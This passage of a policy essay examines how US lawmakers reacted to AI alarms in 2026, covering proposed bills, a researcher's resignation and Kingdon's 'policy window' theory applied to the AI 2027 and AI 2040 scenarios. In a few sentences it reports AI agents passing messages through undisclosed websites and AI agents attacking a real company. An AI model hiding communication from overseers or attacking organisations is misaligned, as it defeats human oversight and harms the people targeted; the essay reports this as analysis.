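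Representative Ted Lieu was promoting a bipartisan bill to make developers build a "kill switch" into every AI system. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a special committee on AI, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected in November that it would criminalise AI that already exists. This is a serious problem for any such ban, because legislators have to define superintelligence by traits a court can recognise before anyone has built it. By November, Casar was prioritising a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that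 builds better AI.

Republicans controlled both chambers, and their leaders showed no urgency. The House had four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a data-centre bill rather than a broader AI bill. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". Many Democrats were already talking about what they would do in 2027 if they won. None of these proposals had become law by early December, when Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency".

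Some Democrats had doubts too. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The lawmaker still supported a special committee, partly because their own staff then wouldn't have to learn about AI.

Coxon's post clearly set off the panic of that week, but Congress had other reasons to worry. That same week, Stan reported, six research groups said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more undisclosed websites to pass messages. Sanders also seems to have arranged his private briefing for senators more because of the break-in than the resignation. News of the briefing appeared one day after Coxon's post, which is very little time to book three prominent speakers, and Sanders said it would cover "the recent incident". He had also held a public event on extinction risk that spring,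 with two Chinese scientists joining by video, and Republicans attacked him for inviting them. He was therefore already concerned before the resignation, which gave him a much larger audience.

### A resignation and a scenario as triggers

A member of Congress could read Coxon's main claim in a few seconds and repeat it accurately. The claim was also news, so reporters could ask every member about it the same day. *AI 2027* took seven weeks to reach its one known reader in high office, and no member of Congress has credited it with inspiring a bill.

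Giving up his shares probably helped Coxon's warning spread, because people rarely give up money to spread a warning they don't believe. But Kokotajlo had made a similar sacrifice when he left OpenAI in 2024, and Congress did not panic. Between the two resignations, Mythos alarmed the White House and AI agents attacked a real company. Comparing two resignations can't prove much, especially since Coxon's colleagues quickly backed him up, but it suggests that his warning spread partly because lawmakers had just seen AI do something dangerous.

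Lawmakers can also learn from a resignation that someone is frightened, but not what to do about it. The members who wanted to act in September had to use proposals that they or their allies already had. A scenario could be more useful, since writing one requires thinking about what governments would do next. *AI 2027* recommended nothing, but *AI 2040* had been public for two months when Coxon resigned. Its main idea is a slowdown that the United States and China can both verify, which none of the bills described above adopts.

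### Ideas that wait for an event

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately, and that policy changes when someone connects them during a brief "policy window". By this account, *AI 2027* could affect policy without persuading Vance in 2025, as long as it left ideas in circulation that officials could use when something like Mythos frightened them.

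The events of 2026 support Kingdon's point about policy windows better than they support the idea that these texts supplied the policies. The White House responded to Mythos with pre-release review, which Biden had tried and Britain was already practising. Vance and Hawley both turned to product liability, which is much older than AI. Casar's ban on recursive self-improvement most closely matches *AI 2027*, because AI that improves AI drives its plot. But the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965. Kokotajlo had also warned the Senate about automated AI research at a hearing only weeks before Casar changed his priority, so the hearing is at least as likely a source as the scenario.

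Aschenbrenner's forecast was partly right. The government intervened suddenly in April 2026, as he had predicted, but instead of starting a state project, officials asked a private company to limit its customers.

The theory is hard to refute if it sets no time limit, because a later event might still make any unused proposal usable. Drafting records would provide a fairer test. If the staff who planned the 2026 reviews or wrote the Sanders-Casar bill worked only from older law, company proposals and government precedents, the two texts supplied nothing that Mythos or Coxon made usable. It would also help to compare governments where few officials had heard of either text but which still had to decide what to do about Mythos. If they chose the same measures as the United States, the texts probably made little difference to the American ones.

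The next serious AI incident will be a better test of the theory, because *AI 2040* has already set out unusual proposals in detail. If officials respond by asking how to track new chips and how American and Chinese inspectors could check each other's data centres, there will be good reason to credit Kokotajlo's team with those ideas. If they return to voluntary promises, liability and pre-release review, the theory will have failed in the case where it was most likely to succeed.
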